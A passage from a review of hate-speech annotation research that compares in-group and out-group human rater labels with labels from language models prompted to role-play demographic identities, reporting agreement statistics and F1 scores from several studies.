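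In Specialized Rater Pools, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues also trained models on each pool's ratings, and no pool's model was the best on every test set. So there is little support for a general rule that in-group labels produce better classifiers. These comparisons also count a classifier as better when it agrees more closely with whoever labelled the test set. If Suvarna and colleagues had tested against out-group labels, the version trained on out-group labels might well have scored highest.

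### Language models told to play a group member

Recruiting enough raters from small groups is slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models instead. They give the model a description, such as "a 30-year-old Muslim woman", and have it label a comment as that person might.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* compares real raters with raters role-played by a language model. For each of about 136,000 labels in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the researchers gave the model the human rater's personal details and asked it to label the same post. They then looked for differences between raters with and without each characteristic, for each kind of target.

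The human labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of rater and target characteristics (46%), and the role-played labels in 65 (3.3%). The human figure may be inflated, because the tests treated each person's ratings as independent of one another. The choice of model does not explain the low role-played figure, because the researchers presented results for Solar, the model whose answers changed most when it was given an identity. On posts that had divided the human raters, Solar's answers with and without an identity still had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Another model, Starling, had a kappa of 0.91, so giving it an identity made hardly any difference.

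In 36 combinations, both the human and the role-played labels showed a significant difference. If the model had imitated people well, groups that used the hateful label more often in reality would also have done so in the role play. But the correlation between the human and role-played bias intensities was −0.105, close to zero. With only 36 cases, the margin of error runs from about −0.42 to 0.23, which leaves room for a weak resemblance but not a strong one. The other three models' correlations ranged from −0.137 to 0.108.

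The match was closer for how often groups disagreed (a correlation of 0.49), so the model could predict to some extent where raters would disagree, but not which group would give the harsher label. Some of its answers resemble caricatures. It found less hate against men when answering as straight people than when answering as others, and more when answering as gay people. The intensity was about 0.9 in size in both cases, although disagreements were infrequent.

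Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested newer models on 1,200 statements from ToxiGen about six groups. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was a member of the target group or of a contrasting majority, such as a Muslim or a Catholic for statements about Muslims. They also ran it without an identity. These are the F1 scores:

| Target group | In-group identity | Out-group identity | No identity |
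|---|---|---|---|
| **Black people** | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| **Mexicans** | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 |
| **Muslims** | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 |
| **Jews** | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| **LGBTQ people** | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 |
| **Women** | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 |

For every target, the model did better with the in-group identity than with the out-group identity, and better still with no identity. (The paper describes the results without an identity as typically falling between the other two, which these figures contradict.) Giving the model any identity made it miss more hate. Without an identity, it missed 46% of the hateful statements about women, compared with 60% when it played a woman and 69% when it played a man.

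The researchers also tried a more elaborate method: the system searched Wikipedia for relevant background and wrote a detailed character before labelling. For Gemini, this raised most scores but made the advantage of characters from the target group less consistent. Across Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, the in-group character did better in eight of twelve comparisons. With Gemini, a white character was more accurate than a Black one on statements about Black people (0.857 versus 0.809).

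None of these scores measures how well the model imitated a group, because they compare its labels with those of ToxiGen crowd workers who had not been matched to the targeted groups. A model could therefore score highly by giving the same labels as people outside the group.

ModelCitizens allows a rough check, since its statements also come from ToxiGen. Real Black raters, LGBTQ raters and women gave posts about their own groups lower toxicity ratings than outsiders did. With the simple instructions, Gemini did the reverse for all three groups, labelling more statements hateful when it played a member than when it played an outsider. The questions and the selection of statements differed, so this isn't a strict test, but Gemini's labels are what one would expect if it relied on the common assumption that people are most sensitive to attacks on their own group.

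These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at role-playing group members. That would not necessarily solve the problem, because the model Orlikowski and colleagues trained on thousands of real ratings still could not use demographic details to predict the ratings of people outside its training data. Tests of a newer model should check whether it can predict how real group members who were not in its training data rate comments about their own group and about other groups.
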